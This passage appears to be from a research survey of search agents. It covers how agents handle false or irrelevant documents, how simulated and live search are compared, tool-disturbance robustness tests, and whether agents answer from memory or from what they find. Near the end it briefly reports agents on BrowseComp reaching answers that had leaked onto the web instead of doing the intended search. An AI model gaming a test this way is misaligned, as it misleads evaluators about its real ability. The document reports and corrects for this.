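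The table compares the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 with GPT-5-mini, another small OpenAI model, at its lowest reasoning effort. Each row after the first gives the results when every document had the stated fault. The figures are percentages of all 400 questions.

| Documents | Search-R1: right | Search-R1: wrong | GPT-5-mini: right | GPT-5-mini: wrong | GPT-5-mini: declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
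| Good | 80.2 | 19.5 | 71.0 | 15.0 | 14.0 |
| Untrustworthy | 79.0 | 21.0 | 62.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Irrelevant | 14.5 | 79.2 | 31.2 | 24.8 | 44.0 |
| False | 10.5 | 89.5 | 29.0 | 26.0 | 45.0 |

Search-R1 almost never declined to answer. When half the documents were false, it answered 51% of the questions correctly, about the rate expected from an agent that treats every document as true. It also almost never mentioned problems with its sources in its reasoning.

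False documents led Search-R1 to miss some questions it could answer from memory. It answered 32% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with no search tool, but at most 21% when it was given only false documents. A search agent can therefore rely too little on its memory as well as too much. GPT-5-mini at medium effort dropped less, from 65.5% to 60%. On BrowseComp-Plus, where memory was almost no help, nearly every system scored close to zero when the documents were false.

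Rousseau and colleagues blame narrow rewards for the brittleness of agents like Search-R1. This is plausible, because an outcome reward gives the same zero for "I don't know" as for a wrong guess, but the GPT models also differ in the rest of their training. Their own agent, SpiqaDR, has only 3 billion parameters, and its reward also depended on retrieving the right papers. It declined to answer 38% of the questions when the documents were irrelevant, so a small agent trained by reinforcement learning can learn to decline. But when the documents were false, it declined only 15% and got 80% wrong.

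The simulator in these tests was imperfect too. The researchers checked 50 documents by hand, with at least two people judging each. In 13 of the 69 judgments of documents meant to be accurate, the reviewer found the document inaccurate, even though the simulator had received the real evidence. The simulator also returned only one document per search, so an agent never saw two sources disagree on the same results page. The false documents weren't written to agree with each other, whereas mistakes on the web are often copied from site to site, which makes them harder to catch by checking a second source.

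ZeroSearch's noisy documents most resemble the irrelevant ones in these tests, so its training may help an agent cope with a search that finds nothing useful. But it gives an agent much less reason to doubt a page with a clear answer, because such answers were usually correct in training. Rousseau and colleagues didn't test a ZeroSearch agent, but they suggest using their simulator for training as well, with rewards that account for the documents' reliability.

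## How is the gap between simulated and live search measured?

Researchers measure the gap between simulated and live search in three ways, which can give opposite results for the same model. Some test one model with both simulated and live search. Some train one model in simulation and another on live search, then test both live. Others compare a model's score with live search to its closed-book score, meaning its score with all tools removed. Researchers tend to use the term "sim-to-real gap" for whichever of these they measured.

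The term comes from robotics. In *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025), the problem is that a policy (an agent's way of choosing actions) learned in a simulator doesn't generalise well to the real world. That could refer to either of the first two measurements. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), which is about networks of smart devices, reports both. It gives the change in a simulation-trained agent's performance on the real system and compares that agent with one trained on the real system.

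### Three differences from one grid

A grid makes the measurements easier to tell apart. Each row is a way of training a model, and each column is a way of testing it.

| Trained with | Tested closed-book | Tested with simulated search | Tested with live search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated search | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
| Live search | $d$ | $e$ | $f$ |

All three quantities start from $c$, the live score of the model trained in simulation:

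- **Transfer change**, $c - b$: how the model's score changes when live search replaces the simulation.
- **Training difference**, $c - f$: how the model compares with a live-trained one when both use live search. A negative number is a shortfall.
- **Search gain**, $c - a$: how much live search adds to what the model can answer closed-book.

In self-search, $a$ and $b$ are nearly the same thing, because a model that writes its own search results has no outside information. The transfer change and the search gain are therefore almost equal. With a simulated engine, these two measures can differ widely. If the engine's prompt contains the correct answer, as in ZeroSearch, $b$ may be higher than any agent could score with a real engine. The transfer change would then be negative even for an excellent agent.

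The next table fills in part of the grid for two models, using average exact match in per cent.

| Model | Simulated test ($b$) | Live test ($c$) | Live-trained model, live test ($f$) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, self-search (Fan and colleagues) | 43.1 | 40.2 | – | Transfer change of −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, simulated engine (Sun and colleagues) | – | 34.5 | 32.8 | Training difference of +1.7 |

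The two rows measure different things, so simulation can look harmful in the first and helpful in the second. Both can happen with a single model. The self-search model scored 2.9 points lower with live search than with its own invented results. Fan and colleagues also tested a version of the same instruction-tuned Llama model trained with Jin and colleagues' method, which scored 37.1% with Google. With live search, the self-search model scored 3.1 points higher than that version.

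It is unclear whether that rival counts as live-trained. Fan and colleagues label it as trained on Wikipedia, but Sun and colleagues say their version of it uses a real search engine. The two papers report identical scores for the Llama-3.2-3B version on all six tests they share, so these appear to be the same models with different labels. Sun and colleagues adapted the baseline's reward for their comparison, so their account probably deserves more weight. But if Fan and colleagues are right, ZeroSearch's 1.7-point lead is over an agent trained with a local retriever, so it isn't a training difference in the sense defined here.

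### How much of the change comes from the engine?

A model may score higher with live search only because the live engine finds better pages, so the transfer change reflects both page quality and how well the model adapts. To help separate these effects, Jin and colleagues tested each of the three agents they had trained with different local retrievers on all three retrievers and Google. One of the two E5 retrievers searches the whole collection exactly, and the other uses a faster approximation that misses some passages.

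The researchers used 512 questions from Bamboogle, SimpleQA and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The following percentages are the share of questions answered correctly across all three tests combined.

| Trained with | Tested with BM25 | Tested with E5, approximate | Tested with E5, exact | Tested with Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 26.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 | 44.1 |
| E5, approximate | 27.3 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 48.0 |
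| E5, exact | 28.9 | 28.5 | 31.3 | 47.3 |

Each agent gained 16 to 21 points when Google replaced the retriever it had trained with. On any one test engine, the choice of training retriever changed scores by at most 4 points, which is within the range of chance for 512 questions. For each of the three local retrievers, the highest-scoring agent had trained with a different one. A positive transfer change in this experiment therefore mostly reflects how much more Google could find than a search of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

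The same agent can also show a large or a negligible transfer change, depending on the test. On SimpleQA, the agents scored between 17% and 27% with their own retrievers and between 54% and 60% with Google. On GPQA, where looking up a fact seldom settles the question, none gained more than 5 points. Jin and colleagues didn't train an agent with Google, so their grid can't provide a training difference.

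Another way to isolate the search engine's effect is to keep the queries fixed. In *ProMMSearchAgent*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about pictures, with one tool for searching text and another for finding similar images. The text tool searched a 2025 copy of Wikipedia during training and Google in the tests. For 246 questions on which the agent had searched for text, the researchers sent the same queries to both engines and had the agent answer from each set of results. It got 64.1% right with Google and 56.1% with Wikipedia.

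Yan and colleagues consider this proof that the agent learned to search in a way that doesn't depend on the engine. The result does show that its queries also work on Google. But even mediocre queries might do better there, because Google has far more pages to choose from. Replaying a live-trained agent's queries through both engines as well could have shown whether the locally trained agent's queries were any worse.

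Testing the starting model in both environments is a useful control. *MobileGym* (2026) does this for agents that operate phone apps, using a simulated phone for training and a real one for the final test. Success rates on the two phones differed by 1.7 points before training and 3.8 points afterwards. If both differences were in the same direction, training in simulation widened the gap by only about 2 points. However, the real-phone test had 59 tasks, so one task is worth 1.7 points.

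### Live training compared with local training

Measuring the training difference is expensive because it requires a live training run. Yan and colleagues did this on a small scale by training two copies of their model for answering questions about pictures. Each copy trained for one pass through the data, with the same settings except for the text search tool. One copy searched Wikipedia locally and the other searched Google. The locally trained copy averaged 48.8% over five tests, and the live-trained copy averaged 1.88 points more, or about 50.7%.

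The tools took 6,018 seconds to respond in live training, about 13 times as long as the 457 seconds in local training. These times exclude generating text and updating the weights, so they don't measure the slowdown of the whole training run. Yan and colleagues put the price of live search at $0.50 per 1,000 calls, somewhat below the lowest estimate quoted earlier.

A difference of 1.88 points is hard to distinguish from chance, since its standard error would be about 1.3 points if the two models' errors were independent. Most of that error comes from one test with only 171 questions, which counts as much in the average as tests with 2,000 or more. More local training also seems to have helped more than live search did. The main version of the agent, which had two passes of local training, averaged 52.9%. A second live pass might have helped the other model too, but it would have cost much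 more.

The comparison is limited in two other ways. Both copies used the same stored results for image searches, so only text search was ever live. The reward also depended partly on whether the model had been right to use a tool at all. This may have made it easier to learn from an incomplete local collection, and Yan and colleagues argue that it did. We therefore can't tell from this result how large the difference would be if the model were rewarded only for right answers.

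A less controlled comparison gives contradictory results. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of ASearcher, a search agent built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, as baselines for their own agent. One version was trained on local documents and the other on the live web. On GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch, both open-ended research tests, the agents searched the live web, with scores reported as pass@4. On the seven usual tests, they searched a local copy of Wikipedia, and the score is the average pass@1.

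| ASearcher version | GAIA (live) | xbench-DeepSearch (live) | Seven usual tests (local) | Searches per question on the live tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained locally | 26.2 | 43.0 | 56.6 | 7.0 |
| Trained on the web | 38.8 | 32.0 | 54.6 | 5.9 |

The web-trained version scored 12.6 points higher than the locally trained one on GAIA and 11 points lower on xbench-DeepSearch. A paper that used only one of these benchmarks would have found a large effect of local training, but the benchmark would have determined whether it was harmful or helpful. GAIA had 103 questions here, and the xbench-DeepSearch percentages are consistent with 100. With those counts, the local version answered 70 questions correctly across both benchmarks and the web version answered 72. The difference on each benchmark is between one and a half and two standard errors, so chance could account for much of both.

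On the seven usual tests, agents may do better with the kind of search they trained with. When both agents used local search, the locally trained version led by 2 to 5 points on each of the four multi-hop tests, but the two were close on the single-hop ones. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, agents did no better with the retriever they had trained with. The results may differ because moving from the web to Wikipedia is a bigger change than moving between two ways of searching Wikipedia.

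### Different habits behind similar scores

Two agents can reach similar scores while working quite differently. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained language models to simulate several kinds of environment, including a search engine with pages that an agent can open. They trained two copies of a 35-billion-parameter agent, one with the simulator and one with a live search engine. They tested both on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks that each involve collecting facts from the web into a table, and calculated an F1 score over the table's cells.

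Before this training, the agent scored 34.0. During the first 60 training steps, the copy trained with simulated search reached 50.3 and the copy trained with live search reached 45.6. The table shows how their average tool use per task changed over the same period.

| Training | Searches | Pages opened |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated search | About 5 to 3.5 | 2.5 to 4.0 |
| Live search | About 5 to 3.5 | 2.5 to 1.5 |

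The agent trained in simulation learned to open more pages, while the live-trained one learned to rely on the short extracts in the search results, a difference that a count of searches alone would not have shown. The Qwen team had instructed the simulator to leave complete answers out of its extracts, so an agent had to open pages to succeed. Extracts from the live engine often contained enough information already, so the live-trained agent learned that it could skip the pages. ASearcher's web-trained version hardly opened pages either, averaging 0.07 per question.

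The extra reading could plausibly have caused the higher score, since the test requires filling in a whole table. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the simulator also differed from the live engine in using invented facts and its own set of tasks. The result is good evidence that training with a deliberately awkward simulator can match or beat live training, but it doesn't show how training with a faithful simulator would compare.

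Researchers also measure how faithfully a simulator reproduces real responses. The Qwen team had a language model compare simulated responses with recorded real ones and grade the simulated ones for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. Search was the hardest environment to simulate, with the best simulator scoring 37.8 out of 100, compared with 68.5 for software engineering. Factual accuracy was generally the weakest of the five qualities. Factual errors matter little when the training world is invented, so a simulator that scores poorly for faithfulness can still be useful for training.

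Faithfulness may matter more for other tasks. When the Qwen team trained an agent for office-style computer work, a simulator that scored 58.7 for faithfulness across all environments raised the agent's test score from 65.4 to 69.7, while one that scored 50.8 raised it only to 66.7. But a faithfulness score can't replace a live test of the agent because it doesn't measure what the agent learned.

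### Disturbing the tools on purpose

Researchers can't tell what to fix from a single number for the gap. In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) proposed sorting the differences by the four parts of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning. The four parts are what the agent observes, the actions it can take, how the environment responds (the transition) and the reward.

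Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, turned this into a test for agents that call software tools. They started with 199 tasks, each of which has a correct tool call, and applied 22 kinds of disturbance based mainly on faults that developers had reported in real systems:

- **Observation:** the user's request contains typing errors, or someone has reworded it or a tool's description.
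- **Action:** the list of tools includes a second tool with the same name, or a similar tool that does the wrong thing.
- **Reward:** a tool's name or description gives a misleading idea of its speed or cost. This is information for choosing a tool, and has nothing to do with the reward used in training.
- **Transition:** the first tool call fails, for example because it times out or the service is receiving too many requests. The model then gets another turn.

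For each group, Zhou and colleagues report the drop

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy without disturbance} - \text{mean accuracy with disturbance}$$

The tests covered 21 models, most of them with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. Observation disturbances lowered every model's score by less than 5 points, and action disturbances usually lowered scores by 10 to 20. Transition disturbances reduced scores by about 30 points on average, and reward disturbances by about 40. Larger models weren't reliably better at handling disturbances. Qwen3-32B was right 75.4% of the time without disturbance, compared with 67.3% for Qwen3-8B, but both fell to about 38% when the first call failed.

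These drops overstate how much accuracy an agent would lose in ordinary use, because the tests always include the disturbance. If one call in 50 failed, a 30-point drop after a failure would reduce average accuracy by only 0.6 points, at least on tasks with a single call. The scoring is also harsh in some cases, because a model gets credit for trying the right tool again even when the first error was a refusal for lack of authorisation. Telling the user might be the better response.

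**Training on random disturbances.** Roboticists often use domain randomisation, which means randomly varying a simulator's conditions, such as friction or lighting, during training. This makes the real world more likely to resemble something the robot has already met. Zhou and colleagues applied the technique to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They used ToolRL, an existing method for training tool use, but replaced its roughly 4,000 clean training examples with disturbed ones. They left out transition disturbances because the static training data couldn't include a tool that fails when the model calls it.

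The table shows the drop in accuracy, in points, for the original ToolRL model and the one trained on disturbed examples. Each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points.

| Disturbance | Clean training | Randomised training |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Action | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Reward | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Transition | 31.5 | 23.1 |

Accuracy without disturbance was about the same for both models, at 63.8% and 64.3%. Zhou and colleagues compared the models question by question and found statistically significant improvements under reward and transition disturbances. The randomised model's training included no transition disturbances, yet its accuracy drop under them was 27% smaller. It seems to have become more persistent. In the 1,194 tests with a failed call, the original model stopped without making another call 380 times, and the randomised model did so about 240 times.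 Some of the extra attempts were wrong, but the total number of failures fell from 808 to 702.

This improvement looks different when compared with the figures for the untrained models. Subtracting the drop from the undisturbed score gives the accuracy after a failed call.

| Model | Undisturbed, before and after ToolRL | After a failed call, before and after ToolRL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.3 → 70.4 | 36.8 → 32.5 |
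| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.8 → 63.8 | 37.1 → 32.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.8 → 62.8 | 34.4 → 33.2 |

Training with clean examples made all three models better when the tools worked and slightly worse when they failed. A test in the training environment would have shown only the improvement. With randomised training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 41.2% of the time after a failed call, better than either the untrained model or the one trained on clean examples. But its accuracy still fell by 23.1 points when a call failed, almost the same as the untrained model's 23.7. Randomisation therefore mostly reversed the extra sensitivity to failures that clean training had caused, while keeping the higher score when the tools worked.

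The Llama figures also show a problem with comparing models by their drops. The drop grew from 17.4 to 29.6 points, but accuracy after a failure fell by only about one point. Most of the increase came from higher accuracy without disturbance. Papers should report both scores and the difference between them.

The results are at best suggestive for search. Some of the 22 disturbances, such as a time-out or a confusing choice of tools, can also occur in live search. But none involves a search that works normally and returns irrelevant or false pages, which is what Rousseau and colleagues tested. Zhou and colleagues also trained only one size of model and used single-turn tasks, whereas an error early in a long search can affect every later query.

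### Making the comparison fair

**Equal search limits.** An agent that makes more searches or reads more pages has more chances to find the answer. By the end of the comparison on WideSearch, the simulation-trained agent was making about 7.5 tool calls per task and the live-trained agent about 5. Its 4.7-point lead may justify the extra calls, but it doesn't show that the simulation-trained agent would score higher with the same number of calls. Researchers could set the same limit on tool calls for both agents or, better, report scores at several limits. The number and length of results per search should also match. Otherwise, an apparent benefit of live search may come only from reading more text.

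Two training runs with identical settings can end with different scores. If these scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, for example, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of about 2.1 points, more than the 1.88-point difference that Yan and colleagues found between live and local training. With five runs of each kind, the standard error would fall to about 0.95 points. Researchers may be able to afford only one live run, but repeating the cheaper simulated run would still show how much scores vary by chance.

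Repeating the final test takes fewer resources, but it measures only the variation in one trained model's answers. *MobileGym* reports the average of four test runs in simulation but only one run on the real phone, where the researchers had to run tasks one at a time and restore the phone's state by hand.

Simulated and live search should be scored by the same grader, not by exact match in one setting and a language-model judge in the other. Even a single grader can make more mistakes in one setting than in another. In MobileGym's real-phone tests, people reviewed all 118 attempts and found that the language-model grader had made 12 errors, five on the starting model's attempts and seven on the trained model's. If the errors had all been in the same direction, they would have changed the comparison between the two models by two tasks out of 59, or 3.4 points, nearly as much as the trained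 model's whole gap between simulation and reality.

Exact match could also favour a simulated engine. If the engine's prompt contains the reference answer, its results will probably use the same wording, and an agent can copy it. A live page might give a singer's birthplace as "McComb, Miss.", leading the agent to a correct answer that scores zero. Such differences in wording could account for part of a fall in score after switching to live search. Reviewing a sample of the answers marked wrong in each setting would help detect this.

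The live web changes, so two agents tested a month apart don't search under quite the same conditions. A search engine may change its ranking, a page may disappear, or someone may publish the answer to a test question. Researchers should test both agents in the same period, ideally alternating between them question by question, and should save each query with its date and results. Others can then check whether an agent failed because it wrote a poor query or because the engine returned nothing useful.

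Saved results also make it possible to replay a fixed set of queries, as Yan and colleagues did. But an archive only has results for queries that someone has already sent. A new agent will word its queries differently, so many of them won't be in the archive. Testing a new agent requires either a live engine or a stored collection of pages large enough to run new searches on.

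## How can one tell whether an agent found an answer or already knew it?

The best way is to ask about facts newer than the agent's training data. Agents score far lower on such questions than on older ones that people find about equally hard. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) attributes the difference to "intrinsic knowledge dependence", in which an agent guesses the answer from memory and searches mainly to confirm it. Its other experiments show that large models can answer many search questions without searching. But they usually gave up those correct answers when their searches found no support, which suggests that they relied too heavily on search.

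### Taking away the search tool

In the first of three tests, the researchers gave six large models four attempts at each question without search, using BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Across the 24 pairings of model and benchmark, the models answered an average of 38.9% of questions correctly in at least one of the four attempts (pass@4). On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% without search and 73.0% with it, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% and 69.8%. Search therefore added 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek, although their final scores were close.

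The closed-book scores probably overstate what the models remember, because a question counts as correct if at least one of four attempts is right. MiniMax's average accuracy per attempt could be anywhere from 11.1% to 44.5%. The prompt also included an instruction to make an educated guess when uncertain. A BrowseComp question contains many clues, so a model with broad knowledge can rule out most candidates without knowing the answer. Some correct guesses may also be luck, as when Fan and colleagues' model gave the correct number of goals, 76, but credited them to the wrong footballer.

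The researchers turned off DeepSeek-V4-Pro's written reasoning for this test but let the GLM and Kimi models reason at length. Reasoning helps models recall facts, so turning it off may partly explain DeepSeek's low closed-book score and its large gain from search.

Closed-book tests can also filter out questions that models answer without searching, and the rule for counting a success can be chosen to suit the purpose. *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long documents, told three models to decline if they weren't confident. It dropped questions that at least two of them answered correctly, which removed 190 of 1,604. *SearchArt* (2026) uses a stricter rule to choose training questions, keeping only those that a model misses in every closed-book attempt. That rule also discards questions the model guessed by luck. This does little harm in a filter, but counting lucky guesses when measuring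 memory would overstate how much the model knows.

### Taking away the evidence

The second test required control over which documents an agent could find. *BrowseComp-Plus*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, had already replaced the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents for 830 BrowseComp questions, with human labels marking those that support each answer. *LiveBrowseComp* removed every supporting document from the index. Agents could search as usual, but they found only irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help.

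The table shows pass@4 in per cent.

| Model | Closed-book | Search with the evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

All six models did worse with this search tool than with no tool at all. The researchers conclude that the agents were using search to confirm their own guesses and went wrong when they found no confirmation. But an agent that relied heavily on memory should have kept a correct guess after a fruitless search, and the agents lost at least three quarters of the correct answers. They may well have started from memory, but they then gave the search results more weight.

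*DRNOISE* (2026) supports this reading. One plausible document with a false claim could mislead research agents even when the available records were enough to find the right answer. Some agents accepted the claim even after retrieving decisive evidence against it.

Giving up a guess that search can't confirm may be reasonable. Suppose an agent's first guess is right 15% of the time, and that searching normally confirms a right guess 70% of the time and never confirms a wrong one. If the search doesn't confirm the guess, the chance that it is right falls to 0.045 / 0.895, or about 5%. These numbers are invented, but the agents in the experiment were in a similar position because they couldn't know that the evidence had been removed.

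A 5% chance is better than none, so the agent should give its guess if a wrong answer carries no penalty. The instructions may have discouraged this. The closed-book prompt required a best guess, whereas the default search prompt included a call for rigorous research and a warning against "unsupported speculation". (The Kimi models had a different search prompt.) Some of the lost answers may therefore have become "I don't know" and others wrong answers, but the paper doesn't give separate counts.

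A fairer comparison would use the same instructions with and without search. It would also include a search tool that returns nothing, to separate the effect of finding no support from the effect of reading misleading documents. These effects can differ. In the broken-retriever experiments, random passages made agents stop searching, but empty results didn't.

### Tracing where the queries come from

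The third test measures what agents do when the evidence is available. The researchers traced where each query's key information first appeared, and called the query model-originated if the information appeared in the model's own reasoning before any search result. More than half of every model's queries were model-originated, rising to over 60% late in the search.

Counting model-originated queries measures something much broader than remembering the answer. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) describes a question whose answer is the mountain bluebird, the state bird of Idaho. The clues include the height of the capitol building and the state's population growth. Kimi K2.6 checked the clues against one state or capital after another, including Austin, Olympia and Sacramento, until it reached Idaho. Many of its queries would probably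 count as model-originated because the names it tried came from memory, but it found the answer by searching.

GLM 5.1 got the same question wrong, answering "Himalayan monal". It misread a clue about a neighbouring country, settled on the Indian state of Uttarakhand and found ways to make the other clues fit. The origin of the queries doesn't distinguish these two attempts very well. Whether the agent drops a candidate that fails its checks matters more.

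Guessing first seems to be common. *SciExplore* (2026) also found that agents often guess a target from memory and then search to confirm or reject it, whereas human experts narrow the candidates with structured filters. Fan and colleagues' small models had a similar habit.

*FORT-Searcher* (2026) uses a narrower signal, flagging an attempt only if the agent proposes the correct answer before retrieving any support for it. Three annotators checked 200 attempts without knowing which ones the program had flagged. They confirmed the behaviour in 89% of the flagged attempts and found it in 3% of the others. The signal identifies early correct answers well, but it doesn't show whether the model remembered the answer or inferred it from the clues. It also misses any early answer the model doesn't write down.

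*SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces both the queries and the facts in the final answer. A language model links each fact to the search result that supplied it, and labels facts with no visible source as prior knowledge. On 100 attempts, its links agreed well with those drawn by people (F1 score of 0.86). On the Curious question, this method could distinguish an agent that guessed only the singer from one that also supplied her birthplace without looking it up.

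Sang and colleagues applied the method to 1,350 attempts by five agents. They combined three measures into one score: how the evidence fits together, how many of the question's clues it covers, and how much the agent relies on unverified memory. A correct attempt outscored an incorrect one by the same agent about 85% of the time. This doesn't show that relying on memory caused the errors, since harder questions could lead to both. Some correct answers scored poorly because they relied on unverified memories that happened to be right.

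### Asking about the last 90 days

LiveBrowseComp then built a new test from recent facts. Annotators wrote 335 questions, starting from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports results and earthquakes, after a program had filtered out the best-known events. Each question had to include at least one clue based on a fact from the previous 90 days, and reviewers dropped it if they could replace all the recent evidence with older pages. They also dropped any question that one of three testers solved within 30 minutes.

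One question asks for the title of a film that was made by two production companies and stars its director. One of the companies is named after a budgeting method from the 1970s. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026, so hardly any model will have learned much about it.

Only part of each question has to be new. Another published example starts from a software flaw disclosed in 2026 but asks when a related, older flaw occurred (2020). A model could guess that year or remember the older flaw. Still, every model scored below 2% without search, so models could rarely answer from memory alone.

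With live search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper's abstract gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but in the full results it ranges from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0 and averages 28.6.

The next table repeats the closed-book pass@4 scores for comparison. The scores with search are averages over four attempts. All figures are percentages except the drop, which is in percentage points.

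| Model | Closed-book, older questions | BrowseComp with search | LiveBrowseComp with search | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |

For five of these six models, the drop is larger than the share of older questions they answered closed-book at least once in four attempts, so losing remembered answers can't easily explain the whole drop. The models with the highest closed-book scores also didn't clearly lose the most. MiniMax's closed-book score was almost twice GLM 5.1's, but its score with search fell slightly less.

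Partial memory could explain some of the rest. An agent that can't name a singer's birthplace may still recognise the singer and skip the first search. On BrowseComp, the agents solved a cluster of questions in very few turns, and that cluster mostly disappeared on LiveBrowseComp. This is consistent with agents often guessing an answer and quickly confirming it, though some older questions may have been easier to search.

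To compare difficulty, the researchers tested people who hadn't written any of the questions. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp ones, in similar amounts of time. This is good evidence that the new questions aren't generally harder. But agents may have particular trouble with recent, obscure pages, for example if their search tool covers such pages poorly or their browser can't read a specialised database.

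The researchers also found that model rankings changed between the tests, which they take as a sign that some models had depended on memory more than others. Most of that change comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which was last on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp. Across all 11 models, the published scores on the two tests correlate at about 0.58 (the paper gives 0.53). Without DeepSeek v3.2, the correlation is 0.81, about the same as the 0.79 the paper reports between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart.

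There is some reason to doubt DeepSeek v3.2's BrowseComp score. The scores *LiveBrowseComp* gives the model on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH are identical to those that *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) copied from the developers' own reports. If *LiveBrowseComp* copied them too, the model may have taken the older tests under different conditions from the new one.

### When an agent misses the key document

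In a comparison Liu and Zhu published in August 2026, agents almost never answered correctly without finding the evidence. They ran six agents on the 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus, with the same search tool and all the evidence available to search. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a document that contained the answer and others didn't. Those that retrieved one were right 73.8% of the time, and those that didn't were right 2.2% of the time. If agents often answered from memory, one would expect the second figure to be much higher.

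The 2.2% is better understood as a limit on how often agents give a correct answer they haven't found support for. Liu and Zhu treat it as a limit on closed-book answering, but three of the six agents used GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had scored between 22.5% and 25.5% closed-book when they were given four attempts and told to guess. The low figure agrees with the evidence-removal test, in which the same three models scored between 2.3% and 9.4%, but it is weak evidence about how much the agents knew.

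Memory can also help an agent find the document. A model that remembers that Britney Spears launched Curious and was born in McComb can search for "Britney Spears McComb" and find her biography. Liu and Zhu's method would count this attempt as a successful retrieval, even though the model knew the answer before it searched. A model that didn't know the singer might never find the page. So in most attempts that didn't retrieve the document, the model's memory had failed too.

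Liu and Zhu acknowledge that their result can't show whether an agent's queries reflect skill at writing them or prior knowledge. Either could also explain why GLM 5.1 did better than gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, in their comparison of agents. On average, GLM 5.1 found 78.7% of the documents containing the answer, compared with 52.0% for gpt-oss-120b. Both used the same search tool, so the difference must come from their queries. GLM 5.1 also needed a median of 14 searches, compared with 33 for gpt-oss-120b, and on 51.9% of the questions it found a document with the answer within its first five searches.

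One could test this by having each model try the 366 questions several times without search. If an agent found the document almost as often for questions it always missed without search as for those it could answer, prior knowledge of the answer would explain little of its success. The agent could still be using partial knowledge, such as the singer's name.

The comparison also casts doubt on LiveBrowseComp's finding that agents used between 24.7% and 32.2% of the supporting evidence they retrieved. LiveBrowseComp counted evidence as used if it appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. But on the 366 questions, Liu and Zhu's agents answered correctly about three quarters of the time when they had found the key document.

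Both figures can be right. An agent may read a document early and not mention it again until it answers, perhaps ten rounds later. Repeated results could also lower the rate. After Liu and Zhu's agents first found a document with the answer, 58% to 74% of their later searches added no new evidence. If the LiveBrowseComp count includes every repeat, an agent that made full use of a document once could still appear to ignore it most of the time.

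Agents sometimes fail to use what they find. In Liu and Zhu's study, 36% to 52% of each agent's wrong or missing answers came after it had retrieved a document containing the answer. Some of these errors were trivial, such as the roughly 20% of Kimi K2.6's wrong answers that were nearly identical to the reference answer or contained it among extra words. Agents also misread documents or ran out of room before answering, and more searching wouldn't fix any of these problems.

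Liu and Zhu repeated part of the study on the live web, with four agents and 200 BrowseComp questions. Because the live web has no labelled documents, a language model judged whether an agent had gathered enough evidence. Agents that did so more often were again more accurate, while the number of searches made little difference. This second study has the same limitation, because an agent that already knows the answer can more easily find evidence for it.

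### How tests go out of date

BrowseComp no longer distinguishes the best agents very well. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (November 2026) lists scores between 87.5% and 93.8% for several recent models. Newer models may be better at searching, but they have also learned from more recent text. If a question required a long search in 2025, newer models may now be able to answer some or all of it from memory, even if its answer key never appeared in their training data.

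Answers can also leak onto the web, where an agent can find them without doing the intended search. Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp results for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved check flagged 11 more unintended solutions by a team of agents. When the company blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still got eight right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. This correction doesn't measure the full effect of leaks because it covers only cases that an earlier check had missed. It does show that a high score on an old test can come from leaked answers rather than memory or skill.

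Wang and colleagues built EvoBrowseComp to address both problems. It has 800 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, whose answers depend on facts from 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2% with search and 9.0% closed-book on the English questions, and 38.3% and 14.0% on the Chinese ones. These scores are averages of single attempts, so they aren't inflated the way pass@4 scores are.

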